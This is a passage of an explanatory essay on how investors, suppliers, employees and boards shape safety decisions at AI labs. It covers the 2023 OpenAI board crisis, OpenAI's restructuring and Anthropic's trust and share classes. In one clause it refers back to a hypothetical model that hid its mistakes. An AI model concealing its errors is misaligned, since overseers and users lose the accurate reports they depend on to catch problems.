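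Spreading money over many gambles makes the fund safer but not the public. If twenty labs rush, the chance that at least one of them causes the trillion-dollar harm rises from 1 per cent to about 18 per cent. Some people make a related argument in online forum debates about who should found AI safety organisations. They say investors can back founders whose results will vary widely because investors can lose only their stakes, while their gains have no limit. In AI safety the losses are as unlimited as the gains, so a collection of bold bets may not produce a net gain. Others reply that most AI safety start-ups are too small to do much damage, but they make an exception for new leading AI labs.

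### Investors with less to gain from a gamble

Much of the labs' recent money came from investors who can't expect venture-style returns. An investor in Anthropic's May 2026 round, at a valuation of $965 billion, would make ten times their money only if the company became worth nearly $10 trillion. These investors can reasonably hope to double or triple their money, but they could still lose all of it, so a gamble that usually fails looks much worse to them. An early backer whose shares have already risen a hundredfold also has a lot to lose.

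A first claim on the proceeds of a sale can also make investors cautious. The legal scholar Gad Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, calls this claim a safety net because it lets investors recover their money from a disappointing sale. Two court cases that Broughman and Wansley discuss suggest that it can encourage either caution or risk-taking.

Trados, a translation software company, was making a small profit when its chief executive proposed a $4 million expansion. The venture investors on the board chose a safe sale over that gamble. The company sold for $60 million, with $52.2 million going to the investors, $7.8 million to three managers and nothing to the ordinary shareholders. But one of the investors had written that he was spending little time on Trados, and Broughman and Wansley think he wanted to give that time to companies that might still become huge.

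At Good Technology, which made security software for mobile devices, investors with a first claim chose to gamble. In March 2015 the board turned down an $825 million offer because it hoped to list the company at more than $1 billion. After poor results in April, one investor on the board still refused to sell for less than $1.5 billion. Another, whose fund also held ordinary shares, wanted to sell quickly. The company ran short of cash and sold for $425 million that September, leaving $40 million for the ordinary shareholders. A first claim gives investors something to protect, but it also reduces their loss if a gamble fails. Their choice seems to depend on whether the company could still earn enough to make a difference to their fund.

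Strategic investors often want something other than a rise in the share price. Weiss cites a survey of 79 corporate venture arms in which only 11 per cent put financial goals ahead of strategic ones. A cloud company would lose a major customer if an AI lab that it funds collapsed, so it has a reason not to risk the lab's survival. The threat of losing a customer is a much weaker reason to avoid endangering the public, and Weiss points out that a company seeking early access to new technology may want the lab to move faster.

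Some investors, including large pension funds and asset managers such as BlackRock, own a small part of almost everything, so a disaster would hurt their other holdings. In the worked example, an investor with 1 per cent of the lab would gain $20 million on average if the lab rushed. If the same investor also owned 1 per cent of everything the disaster would damage, it would lose $100 million on average on those holdings, so it should want the lab to be careful. The fund that owned nearly the whole lab would have to bear a fifth of all the harm before it had the same reason to prefer caution.

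This weakens the premise that external harm costs investors nothing, especially for a listed company whose shares are held by ordinary pension funds. But the value of a share portfolio doesn't reflect every kind of harm. It falls much more when a disaster closes factories than when it kills retired people.

### When the harm costs the owners

A lab's owners also lose money from the harm it causes if customers leave, insurers raise their prices or victims win in court. Weiss notes that a safety feature can increase a company's value by preventing lawsuits, bad publicity and attention from regulators. For ordinary accidents, the prospect of these losses may be enough to make a profit-seeking investor want good safety work.

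Liability works less well for the largest harms, because a company can't pay out more than it has. Suppose that in the worked example the disaster happens only when the lab has succeeded, and that the courts then take all $50 billion. The victims would recover a twentieth of their losses. This risk would reduce the average value of the fund's stake by $500 million, to $4.5 billion, still more than the careful lab's $3 billion. Broughman and Wansley say that venture investors escape risks that appear after they have sold their shares and risks that fall on outsiders because the company has run out of money.

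A rich lab has more to lose than a new start-up and can pay for larger accidents. Yet even Anthropic's cash and the proceeds of its listing would cover less than a quarter of a trillion-dollar harm, and it needs that money for computing. An insurer that covered the whole trillion in the example would have to charge at least $10 billion, which would make rushing unprofitable. But a policy capped at $10 billion would need to cost only about $100 million, too little to change the fund's decision.

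Anthropic described many of these dangers to investors before it sold them shares. Its filing devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Those pages contained 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The warnings include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

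US law requires such a filing to cover risks to shareholders' money, which differ from risks to the public. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing contained little about the risks to everyone else and called for a second prospectus on them. The two kinds of risk overlap, however. Anthropic warned that a serious accident with any leading AI model could hurt its business, even if its own models were not involved. Anthropic's investors therefore have a reason to want other labs to be careful. A careless lab would also bear only part of the AI industry's losses from an accident, because its competitors would bear the rest.

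Mowshowitz thought the filing played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to give up money for safety. If he is right, the company may have expected investors to dislike such sacrifices, though companies also tend to write these documents cautiously for legal reasons.

Human extinction is a special case because investors who bet against a lab's shares, expecting it to kill everyone, could never collect their winnings. The share price therefore need not reflect that outcome. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) satirised the problem with a list of imaginary risk factors, in which a company starts to estimate its "terminal value" and then reconsiders the term.

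Investors would also die if AI killed everyone, which gives them a strong personal reason for caution. But that reason affects their decisions only if they believe in the danger and think they can reduce it.

Large banks raise a similar problem, because their failure can hurt millions of people who own no shares in them. Governments have tried to discourage reckless banking partly by aligning managers' interests with investors'. The legal scholar Steven Schwarz argues that this can't be enough, since a risk may be worth taking for a bank's investors and still leave the public worse off. Global Solutions Initiative's *Addressing excessive risk taking in the financial sector* traces the problem to company law, which requires managers to judge a risk by its effect on the firm and its investors. If the same is true of AI labs, paying managers in shares will make them serve investors better but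 won't make them more careful about harm to the public.

### Financial risk and safety risk

Financial risk, meaning how widely an investor's returns might vary, is different from safety risk, the chance that somebody gets hurt. So far, rushing has been riskier in both senses, but it can also be the safer choice financially. Selling a finished model today brings in reliable revenue. Holding it back for a year of safety research is a financial gamble, because customers might trust the resulting product more or might leave for competitors in the meantime. An investor who dislikes risk could easily prefer to sell now.

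Weiss shows how this can happen with an imaginary AI start-up called Alpha, which is worth $100 million and has two equal owners. Its managers want to add a safety feature that would benefit the public. The feature has an even chance of raising Alpha's value to $120 million, for instance by preventing lawsuits, or lowering it to $90 million because of its cost. On average Alpha gains $5 million, so an ordinary owner gains $2.5 million and supports the feature.

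Now suppose the other owner can't receive more than $50 million, under a limit like the one OpenAI used to place on its investors' profits. This owner gets $50 million if the feature succeeds and $45 million if it fails, so the feature costs them $2.5 million on average. They will vote against the feature unless they care enough about the public benefit to accept that loss. The limit has made them more cautious with money, and therefore less willing to pay for safety.

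Investors who can tolerate losses may therefore be useful to a lab that wants to do years of research before it sells anything. A bank that wanted regular repayments would have been very unlikely to lend to Safe Superintelligence, which had no product to sell. With patient investors, a lab doesn't have to release something every few months to pay its bills, though there is no guarantee that its research will make AI safer.

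Weiss's example depends on the safety feature paying for itself on average. Many of the precautions that critics most worry labs will skip would not pay for themselves, such as abandoning a profitable model because of a small chance that it could help someone make a biological weapon. An investor who cares only about returns has no reason to support such a precaution, however much financial risk they are willing to take.

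## How investors influence a lab with and without votes

Investors who would profit from a gamble still need a way to make the lab take it. They may have legal rights over the lab's decisions, or they may supply something the lab would struggle to replace.

### Rights in an ordinary venture deal

A start-up's founders usually begin with control of its board, the group of directors who can hire and dismiss the chief executive, and give up some of that control each time they raise money. In the usual pattern, as Weiss describes it, the venture firm that leads a large round gets a board seat, while smaller investors may only be able to send an observer. After a few rounds, founders and investors have equal numbers of directors, often with an extra one whom both sides accept to break ties. Investors may later gain a majority. Their share of shareholder votes also rises as the company issues them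 new shares.

Investors can block some decisions without a majority, because their contracts give them vetoes over major steps such as raising more money. A veto protects them if inexperienced founders are about to accept a poor offer. Investors can also misuse it, for instance to stop another firm from leading a funding round they want to lead themselves. These vetoes don't normally cover product releases, so an investor who wanted a lab to launch a model sooner would have to persuade the board.

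Venture firms also keep some power by investing in stages. They give a company enough money for a year or two, then decide whether to invest again. The finance scholar William Sahlman, whom Weiss quotes, called this practice "the key to the relationship between the entrepreneur and the venture capitalist". A company that is running out of cash can look for other investors, but they will wonder why the existing ones, who know it best, have refused. The existing investors can therefore ask for a change of strategy in return for more money. Weiss suggests that they could demand the early release of an unsafe product, but gives no example.

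### Founders with the upper hand

The most sought-after companies can refuse many of these terms. Seven technology companies (AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC) bought $26 billion of stock alongside Anthropic's public offering, and their shares carry no votes except where the law requires them. The founders' majority comes from a single special share that always carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote, according to Anthropic's filing, so they keep it when the company issues more stock. At Thinking Machines, Murati's board vote reportedly outweighs all the other directors' votes combined.

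Investors can't count on founders to stay. Lilian Weng co-founded Thinking Machines, left about a year after it raised $2 billion, and went back to OpenAI. Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* recalls that an earlier Axios article suggested venture firms should demand stricter terms to keep founders in place. Instead, founders gained more chances to sell shares early. Axios thinks AI founders leave more readily partly because many are researchers at heart, and partly because they can easily start or join another valuable company.

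A founder whom investors consider irreplaceable can also win an argument by threatening to leave. Weiss compares this to an investor's threat to withhold money, since either could ruin a start-up. Investors at the leading labs therefore probably aren't outvoting founders to force them to take risks. If they have much influence, it must come from something other than their votes.

### Influence without votes

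Weiss argues that we should ask who is most indispensable to an AI start-up as well as who has the votes. Investors supply money, cloud companies supply computing power and sometimes data, and founders and researchers supply knowledge. Any of them can put pressure on the board by threatening to withhold what they supply. This informal control can influence even directors who have no financial stake and care only about the public.

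Weiss illustrates this with an imaginary start-up that has almost run out of money and whose directors want to do as much good as possible. They could add a safety feature that would make their first product 10 units more valuable to society but slightly less profitable. Their only investor threatens to close the company unless the directors release the product now, without the feature. Their choice depends on how much good or harm the product would do.

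| Value to society without the feature | Value with the feature | Directors' choice without the threat | Directors' choice under the threat | Loss to society from the threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Don't release | Let the company close | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Add the feature and release | Let the company close | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Add the feature and release | Release without the feature | 10 |

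In the last case, directors who are neither corrupt nor careless give in because a less safe product still does more good than none. To resist, they would have to prefer closing the company to accepting any avoidable risk. Weiss thinks such directors would also do harm, because they would turn down useful products.

On this account, investors can reduce a product's safety margin but can't make honest directors release something they believe is harmful overall. The directors' honesty is a limited safeguard, though, because nobody can measure a new model's value to society before its release, and directors who want their company to survive have a motive to believe that value is positive.

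The threat also has to be believable. An investor that closes a lab loses its own stake, and a lab with plenty of cash or other willing investors can ignore the demand. Weiss's argument is therefore strongest for a lab that depends on one supplier and has little time to find another.

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's investors had almost no formal power when its board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. A nonprofit controlled the business, and the nonprofit's board could replace the chief executive without the investors' approval. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion and supplied OpenAI's computing power, but it had no seat on the board.

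Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, came from outside the company. OpenAI's employees were about to sell some of their shares to investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital. The planned price valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation early that year.

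On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision just before the public did. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned.

On Saturday, investors pressed the board to bring Altman back, and the share sale was now in doubt. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the board had fired Altman over a breakdown in communication, not wrongdoing or a safety problem.

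On Sunday, Altman returned to the office for talks, which failed. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Late that night, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft.

On Monday, most of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. According to Weiss, some investors considered valuing their stakes in OpenAI at zero.

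Late on Tuesday 21 November, the board agreed to take Altman back. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept a seat. The share sale went ahead over the following months.

This closely matches Weiss's theory. The directors had full legal authority and the outside ones had no shares, yet they gave way in five days to people who supplied what the company needed. Microsoft had the money and computing power, and its job offer made the employees' threat to leave much more serious. Without that offer, hundreds of people would have had to find work separately, spreading their knowledge across many companies.

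It is harder to say how much the investors contributed. Employees may have been loyal to Altman, angry with the board or worried about their shares, and most probably had more than one reason to sign. Many stood to lose a large sum within weeks because of the pending sale, so their interests were close to those of the investors. We can't tell from the letter which motive mattered most.

### Did the board lose because it didn't explain itself?

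A rival explanation is that the directors handled the dismissal badly. The employees complained in their letter that the board had never given them written evidence for its accusations. The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI's new board hired to investigate, concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or advance notice to important stakeholders, and had not expected to destabilise the company. On this view, a board with the same powers could have upheld the dismissal if it had published its reasons, prepared a successor and spoken to Microsoft first.

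Testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose, gave this explanation some support. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Much of the evidence had come from Murati. The board therefore had detailed accusations it could have described to staff. Sutskever also thought the directors had rushed because they were inexperienced, and he had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal.

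*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that when the case went to trial in 2026, former directors testified that Altman had misled them. The jury found against Musk on 18 May. It was not deciding whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman, so the verdict neither confirms nor refutes the directors' testimony.

The two explanations make different predictions. If poor communication was the problem, people who knew the evidence should have supported the dismissal more than those who didn't, and a better prepared board should be able to remove a popular founder. If informal control was the problem, the dismissal would have failed even if the board had fully explained it, once Microsoft had offered every employee a job.

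Murati and Sutskever knew the evidence better than almost anyone, and both signed the letter. This counts against the idea that an explanation alone would have saved the board. Sutskever wrote at the time that he wanted to reunite the company, which sounds like Weiss's director who gives in to prevent a collapse. But both had just seen most of their colleagues threaten to leave, so their signatures don't show what those colleagues would have done if they had read the memo on Friday.

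The explanations are also partly compatible. OpenAI's directors couldn't rely on their legal powers alone. They needed to win over both the staff and Microsoft, because either could leave them in charge of an almost empty company. Their silence probably made things worse, and it was so damaging because they depended on other people's cooperation.

These events also don't show that investors wanted less safety. WilmerHale concluded that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later said Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, so their distrust was at least partly about safety. Investors had an obvious reason to support a successful chief executive, whatever they thought about safety.

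The effects on safety may still have been bad. The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried told Gioino in an interview that the directors most concerned about safety lost their seats and that leading safety researchers later left. He thinks the board achieved "the exact opposite of their mission". Later directors at OpenAI would also know what happened to the board that dismissed Altman.

### Funding that depended on a new structure

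Investors' influence is easier to see in OpenAI's next two large funding rounds, because the investors attached written conditions to their money. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a $157 billion valuation. The investors could ask for their money back, reportedly with 9 per cent interest, if OpenAI had not restructured within two years. They wanted it to become a more conventional company without limits on their profits.

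SoftBank went further in March 2025, when it agreed to lead an OpenAI funding round of up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. OpenAI would receive the first $10 billion soon afterwards and the rest by the end of the year. If OpenAI had not restructured by 31 December, the round could shrink to $20 billion. The two deals together put $26.6 billion at risk.

OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, two months before SoftBank's deadline. The change removed the limits on profits, though the nonprofit kept formal control after the attorneys general of California and Delaware examined the plan. SoftBank paid the rest of its investment.

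This is good evidence that investors could help to change how a lab was organised, but it doesn't prove that they forced the change on unwilling managers. Altman also wanted a structure that would make it easier to raise money, and SoftBank's deadline gave him a strong argument with regulators and his own board. Fried makes a similar point in his interview with Gioino, saying that once OpenAI needed large sums, it had to adapt the nonprofit structure it had started with, and nobody could design the best arrangement from scratch.

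The conditions also concerned ownership and profit rather than the release of any model. In 2026 Amazon promised a further $35 billion if OpenAI went public or reached a technological milestone, which is closer to the pressure that critics fear. A lab that expects a large payment for reaching a milestone has a reason to reach it sooner, even if nobody asks it to do less testing. OpenAI could also wait and go public instead, so the effect depends on which condition its managers expect to meet first.

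### How much Anthropic needs its investors

Weiss's argument depends on whether a lab needs its investors' next payment, and Anthropic's finances seem to weaken it. The company listed with $131 billion in hand and then raised $117.6 billion by selling new shares. Tully (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that its business also produced about $3.45 billion more cash than it used in the first half of 2026. A start-up in this position can refuse an investor's demands for a long time.

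But Anthropic has also promised to buy a huge amount of computing power, and reports about its first filing in October gave different totals. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, reported $417 billion, which covers only leases, such as those for data centres and chips. Mowshowitz put the commitments at roughly $800 billion, which also includes contracts to buy computing from cloud companies.

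A breakdown in Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) helps explain the gap. At the end of June, Anthropic had $265.6 billion of purchase commitments and $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. New and amended agreements after June added about $245 billion. These three figures add up to $832 billion, but they overlap, so the real total at that point was probably nearer to Mowshowitz's figure. The $417 billion is presumably the June leases plus those Anthropic signed later.

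| Reported total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $417 billion | Future leases for computing and infrastructure |
| $630 billion | Seven large contracts, about 70 per cent of which Anthropic can't cancel |
| Roughly $800 billion | An estimate of all purchases and leases, from the October filing |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total on 2 November |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic's own total on 10 November |

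When the money is due matters more than the total. Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion of these commitments in the twelve months from the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). It expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

Anthropic could probably cover its computing commitments and other expenses for four years without new investors, even if it stopped growing. If its revenue stayed at the level of the third quarter of 2026, about $17 billion a quarter, it would take in about $288 billion by the end of 2030. Its cash and the proceeds of the listing would bring the total to $537 billion. After paying for its computing commitments, it would have about $85 billion left, or $20 billion a year, for salaries and everything else. But if revenue fell by a third and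 stayed there, Anthropic couldn't pay even for the computing.

These commitments therefore make Anthropic depend more on its customers than on its investors. Anthropic owes nearly $1.4 billion a week in the first year, and it has to pay much of that whether or not it has a new model to sell. If it delays a model by a week for more tests, customers keep using its existing models, so it doesn't lose that whole sum. But if customers start leaving for a competitor's better model, its revenue will fall much faster than its costs. A lab with lower fixed costs could delay a release for longer.

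According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company must reserve computing power long before it can tell how much customers will spend. Reserving too little would send customers to competitors, and reserving too much could leave Anthropic unable to pay. He said the company plans for growth near the tenth percentile, a forecast that actual growth should exceed about nine times in ten. If Anthropic keeps to that plan, the pressure to release models quickly should be weaker than the totals suggest.

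### Investors that are also suppliers

Many of Anthropic's contracts are with its own shareholders. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic has to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion for cloud capacity, whether or not it uses it.

Some suppliers also guarantee payments for Anthropic's computing. Lenders worry that a young company may not be able to keep paying for decades. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute*, Broadcom and Google have therefore agreed to bear part of the losses if Anthropic or Fluidstack, a company that develops data centres for it, stops paying. One company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt. Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it, as Cape Fear Advisors calculate in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A supplier could slow Anthropic's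 growth by refusing to give another guarantee, without needing a vote.

Amazon can invest up to $5 billion more in Anthropic, and has a credit facility for it that opens as Amazon delivers computing capacity, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Venture firms usually set targets for the company they fund, but here Amazon has to meet the targets. The facility still ties how much Anthropic can borrow to how much of Amazon's computing it takes.

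Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX, the owner of its competitor xAI. It pays $1.25 billion a month under a contract that either side can end with 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. If the contract ended suddenly, Anthropic would be short of computing power, since it has said that customers want more than it can supply. SpaceX could threaten to end it, but doing so would cost SpaceX $15 billion a year in revenue.

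Anthropic has reduced its dependence on any one supplier by running its models on four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. It could refuse an unreasonable demand from one of them and keep operating, and its contracts bind the suppliers as well as Anthropic. OpenAI had no comparable alternative to Microsoft in 2023.

These suppliers may not want Anthropic to take risks with safety. A cloud company with a fixed contract gets paid even if Anthropic stops training a model for a month, as long as Anthropic doesn't run out of money. It has more reason to object to a pause long enough to threaten those payments. These companies have the means to influence Anthropic, but there is no public evidence that any of them has asked it to release a model early or used that influence to weaken its safety work.

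### Employees as owners

The events at OpenAI showed that employees can be as powerful as investors. Owning shares gives employees a reason to use that power to protect the company's value. It also makes leaving over a disagreement expensive if they can't sell the shares first, as many OpenAI staff couldn't in November 2023.

Regular share sales change this, because an employee who has already sold several million dollars of stock can afford to resign and speak publicly. But such sales also let people profit from a fast launch before its dangers appear, and avoid losses on the shares they sold if an accident happens later. By October 2025, OpenAI's current and former employees had sold $6.6 billion of shares in a single offer, at a valuation of $500 billion, so many of them had both options.

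Many people at Anthropic plan to give away much of their wealth. Its co-founders have pledged 80 per cent of theirs, and the company matches employees' donations. Rijo reports that it recorded a $2.0 billion charge for this matching in the third quarter of 2026. People who won't keep the money might seem to have less reason to care about the share price.

A pledge to donate can make a financial gamble more attractive. The founder in the earlier example preferred a certain $30 million to a 10 per cent chance of $500 million, because each extra dollar mattered less than the last. A donor may value each dollar about equally, since ten times as much money can pay for about ten times as many malaria nets. The gamble is then worth $50 million on average, more than the certain $30 million, so rushing looks better.

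This applies only if the donor ignores the harm that rushing could do to other people. Anyone who gives to charity out of concern for others should count that harm too, and many of Anthropic's early employees joined because they were worried about AI. For them, a pledge may be a sign that they would accept a lower share price to prevent a disaster. But they may also come to see the company's growth as good because it pays for good causes, which could make it easier to justify a launch they would otherwise question.

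The donations could also affect outside scrutiny. Some of the money will probably go to groups that study or test AI models, including Anthropic's. Critics worry that these groups will avoid calling for strict limits on a company whose shares fund their work, even if no donor asks them to. The worry is reasonable, but how serious it is depends on how much of the groups' money comes from Anthropic's employees. Governments and other foundations also fund this work, and employees who disagree with the company can fund its critics.

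Anthropic has also given employees some formal power. According to its filing, staff other than the founders receive special shares after the listing, which carry votes on a few matters but no right to profits. Mowshowitz reads the rules as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust that appoints most of the directors. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to defeat their board, whereas Anthropic's could do something similar by voting with the founders. Employees could still vote after selling or donating all their other shares, because the special shares are separate from ordinary stock.

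## Boards and trusts meant to put safety before profit

OpenAI and Anthropic both expected that their investors might one day want something bad for the public. Each therefore gave some control of the business to a body that has no financial stake in it and whose job is to protect the company's purpose. At OpenAI this body is the nonprofit that created the company, and at Anthropic it is a trust with seats for five people. If these bodies can stop a dangerous release, investors' influence matters much less than critics think.

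A board or trust needs legal power over a decision and enough information to use that power well. It also has to withstand the reaction to what it decides, which OpenAI's board could not do after it dismissed Altman in November 2023.

### What public benefit status adds

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, so their directors are allowed to put safety ahead of shareholders' returns. Weiss doubts that this changes much. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation can already spend money on safety if they can plausibly argue that it will pay off in the long run, and courts rarely question their judgement. Venture investors also seldom sue the companies they back, because they worry about their reputations.

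The status doesn't oblige directors to choose safety, either. Delaware law requires them to balance shareholders' interests against the public's, but doesn't set how much weight each should get. Only shareholders can sue them for balancing these interests badly, so someone harmed by a model can't use this rule unless they own shares. In a listed company, the shareholders suing must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

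Owners can also drop public benefit status. Musk founded xAI as a public benefit corporation in 2023, but it had dropped that status by May 2024, the month it announced $6 billion of new funding. The public learned of the change from CNBC more than a year later. There is no evidence that investors asked for it, but xAI had no guardian who could have objected.

### OpenAI's limit on profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, so it had no shares to sell. In March 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money, and the nonprofit's board kept control of it. Only a minority of board members could own a stake in the company, and those who did couldn't vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission.

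The new company also capped what investors and employees could earn. The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they had put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later investors. If an early investor's $10 million had returned $3 billion, the investor would have kept $1 billion and the nonprofit would have received the rest.

A cap on investors' returns can make a reckless gamble less attractive by limiting the largest payoffs, but only if the cap is low enough. In the earlier worked example, a fund's $1 billion stake would be worth $3 billion in a careful lab and would have a 10 per cent chance of being worth $50 billion in a rushed one. A cap of 100 times the investment would not affect either figure. A cap of 20 times would cut the average value of rushing from $5 billion to $2 billion, so the fund would prefer the careful lab. With any cap above 30 times, it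 would still prefer the rushed one. OpenAI also reportedly agreed to let its cap rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, which would have increased it about sixfold within a decade.

Weiss doubts that even a tight cap would have restrained strategic investors, because it doesn't limit the other benefits they want from a lab. Microsoft, for example, could earn money by selling computing power to OpenAI and by putting OpenAI's models into its own software. A cap can also make owners less willing to pay for safety, as in Weiss's example of the start-up Alpha.

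OpenAI removed the cap in its October 2025 restructuring. It had originally planned to end the nonprofit's control as well. In April 2025 *Not for Private Gain*, a letter from a group that included AI researchers, legal scholars and three Nobel laureates, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan. The following month OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The nonprofit's board had been willing to consider giving up that control, so the nonprofit kept it partly because state officials could refuse the plan.

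### The OpenAI Foundation

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove every director of the company. It also owns 26 per cent of the shares, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). That stake would be worth about $325 billion at the November 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion. The Foundation's directors can't keep the money, but the Foundation plans to give away hundreds of billions of dollars, so it now has its own financial reason to want the shares to rise.

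The attorneys general set conditions before allowing the restructuring, and the most important concern safety. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to the company's safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. The power to halt a release would have helped in the earlier example of a model that hid its mistakes, because the lab's safety framework set no limit that could have stopped the launch.

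Fried and Reiter explain in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that the company's directors must ignore investors' interests entirely when they decide matters of safety and security. The law requires other public benefit corporations only to balance those interests against others. A director could still vote for a risky release, but could not defend the vote by pointing to the shareholders' profits.

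OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of employees, assesses a new model and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone standing in for him, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee doesn't have to approve each release, so it has to notice a problem and choose to intervene.

The Foundation's check on the company depends largely on how separate their boards are. When Fried and Reiter wrote, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so directors who halted a release would largely have been overruling themselves. The exception was Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning who chairs the safety committee. Under the conditions, the Foundation had a year to find a second director who was not on the company's board. In September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI.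 He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mostly handing out grants. But she thought it would be hard for directors who serve on both boards "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". An advantage of the overlap is that people who attend the company's meetings know more about its models than outsiders would.

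The conditions could also change. A Fortune (2026) article about Fried and Reiter's work quoted a prediction that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure lowered the price investors would pay in a public offering. OpenAI has not yet gone public, so investors can still ask for something in return for their money, as they did in 2024 and 2025.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

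Anthropic announced its trust in September 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as five people with no financial interest in the company, who would choose a growing share of the board and eventually a majority. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. At first they controlled one of the board's five seats.

The trust's appointees became a majority of the seven-seat board in April 2026, when the trust chose Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, as its fourth director. They lost that majority in May, when Jay Kreps, another of the four, resigned. His seat was still empty in late October. The remaining trust appointees were Narasimhan, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors. The other three directors were Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's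 president; and Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital.

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says the chief executive could break a tie under the rules in force before the listing. So for at least five months, the trust's appointees could not have outvoted Amodei if the other two directors agreed with him. Nothing suggests that they tried. The trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling the seat, but didn't while the company was preparing to list its shares.

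The trust has no direct say over most decisions. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that, according to Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They choose directors and give advice, but the directors decide for themselves.

The trust may have stronger powers over some unusual decisions. A few days before the filing, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article carried by Bilanz, reported that the trust could block important decisions under terms Anthropic had not disclosed. Loops also found that Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees could then ask their directors to object. An ordinary release probably wouldn't count as a transfer, because customers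 use the model without receiving a copy.

### Five kinds of share

Anthropic divided its stock into five classes in the October 2026 filing. Classes A and N carry a share of the company's profits, and the other three carry only votes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | What it earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders | General shareholder matters, with one vote per share but never more than 49.9 per cent of the total while Class F exists | A full share of profits |
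| N | Mainly strategic investors such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | The same as Class A |
| F (one share) | A company that belongs to the seven founders | General shareholder matters, including the directors whom the trust doesn't choose, with 50.1 per cent of the votes | Nothing |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of four of the seven directors | Nothing |
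| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | Nothing |

Anthropic also put Class N shares worth about 5 per cent of the company into a fund of its own, which can give to charities or support its mission in other ways.

Each of Anthropic's seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Each holding was worth about $20 billion at the offer price, and together the founders owned roughly a tenth of the company. They have promised to give away most of this stock, and would keep their majority of the general votes even if they did.

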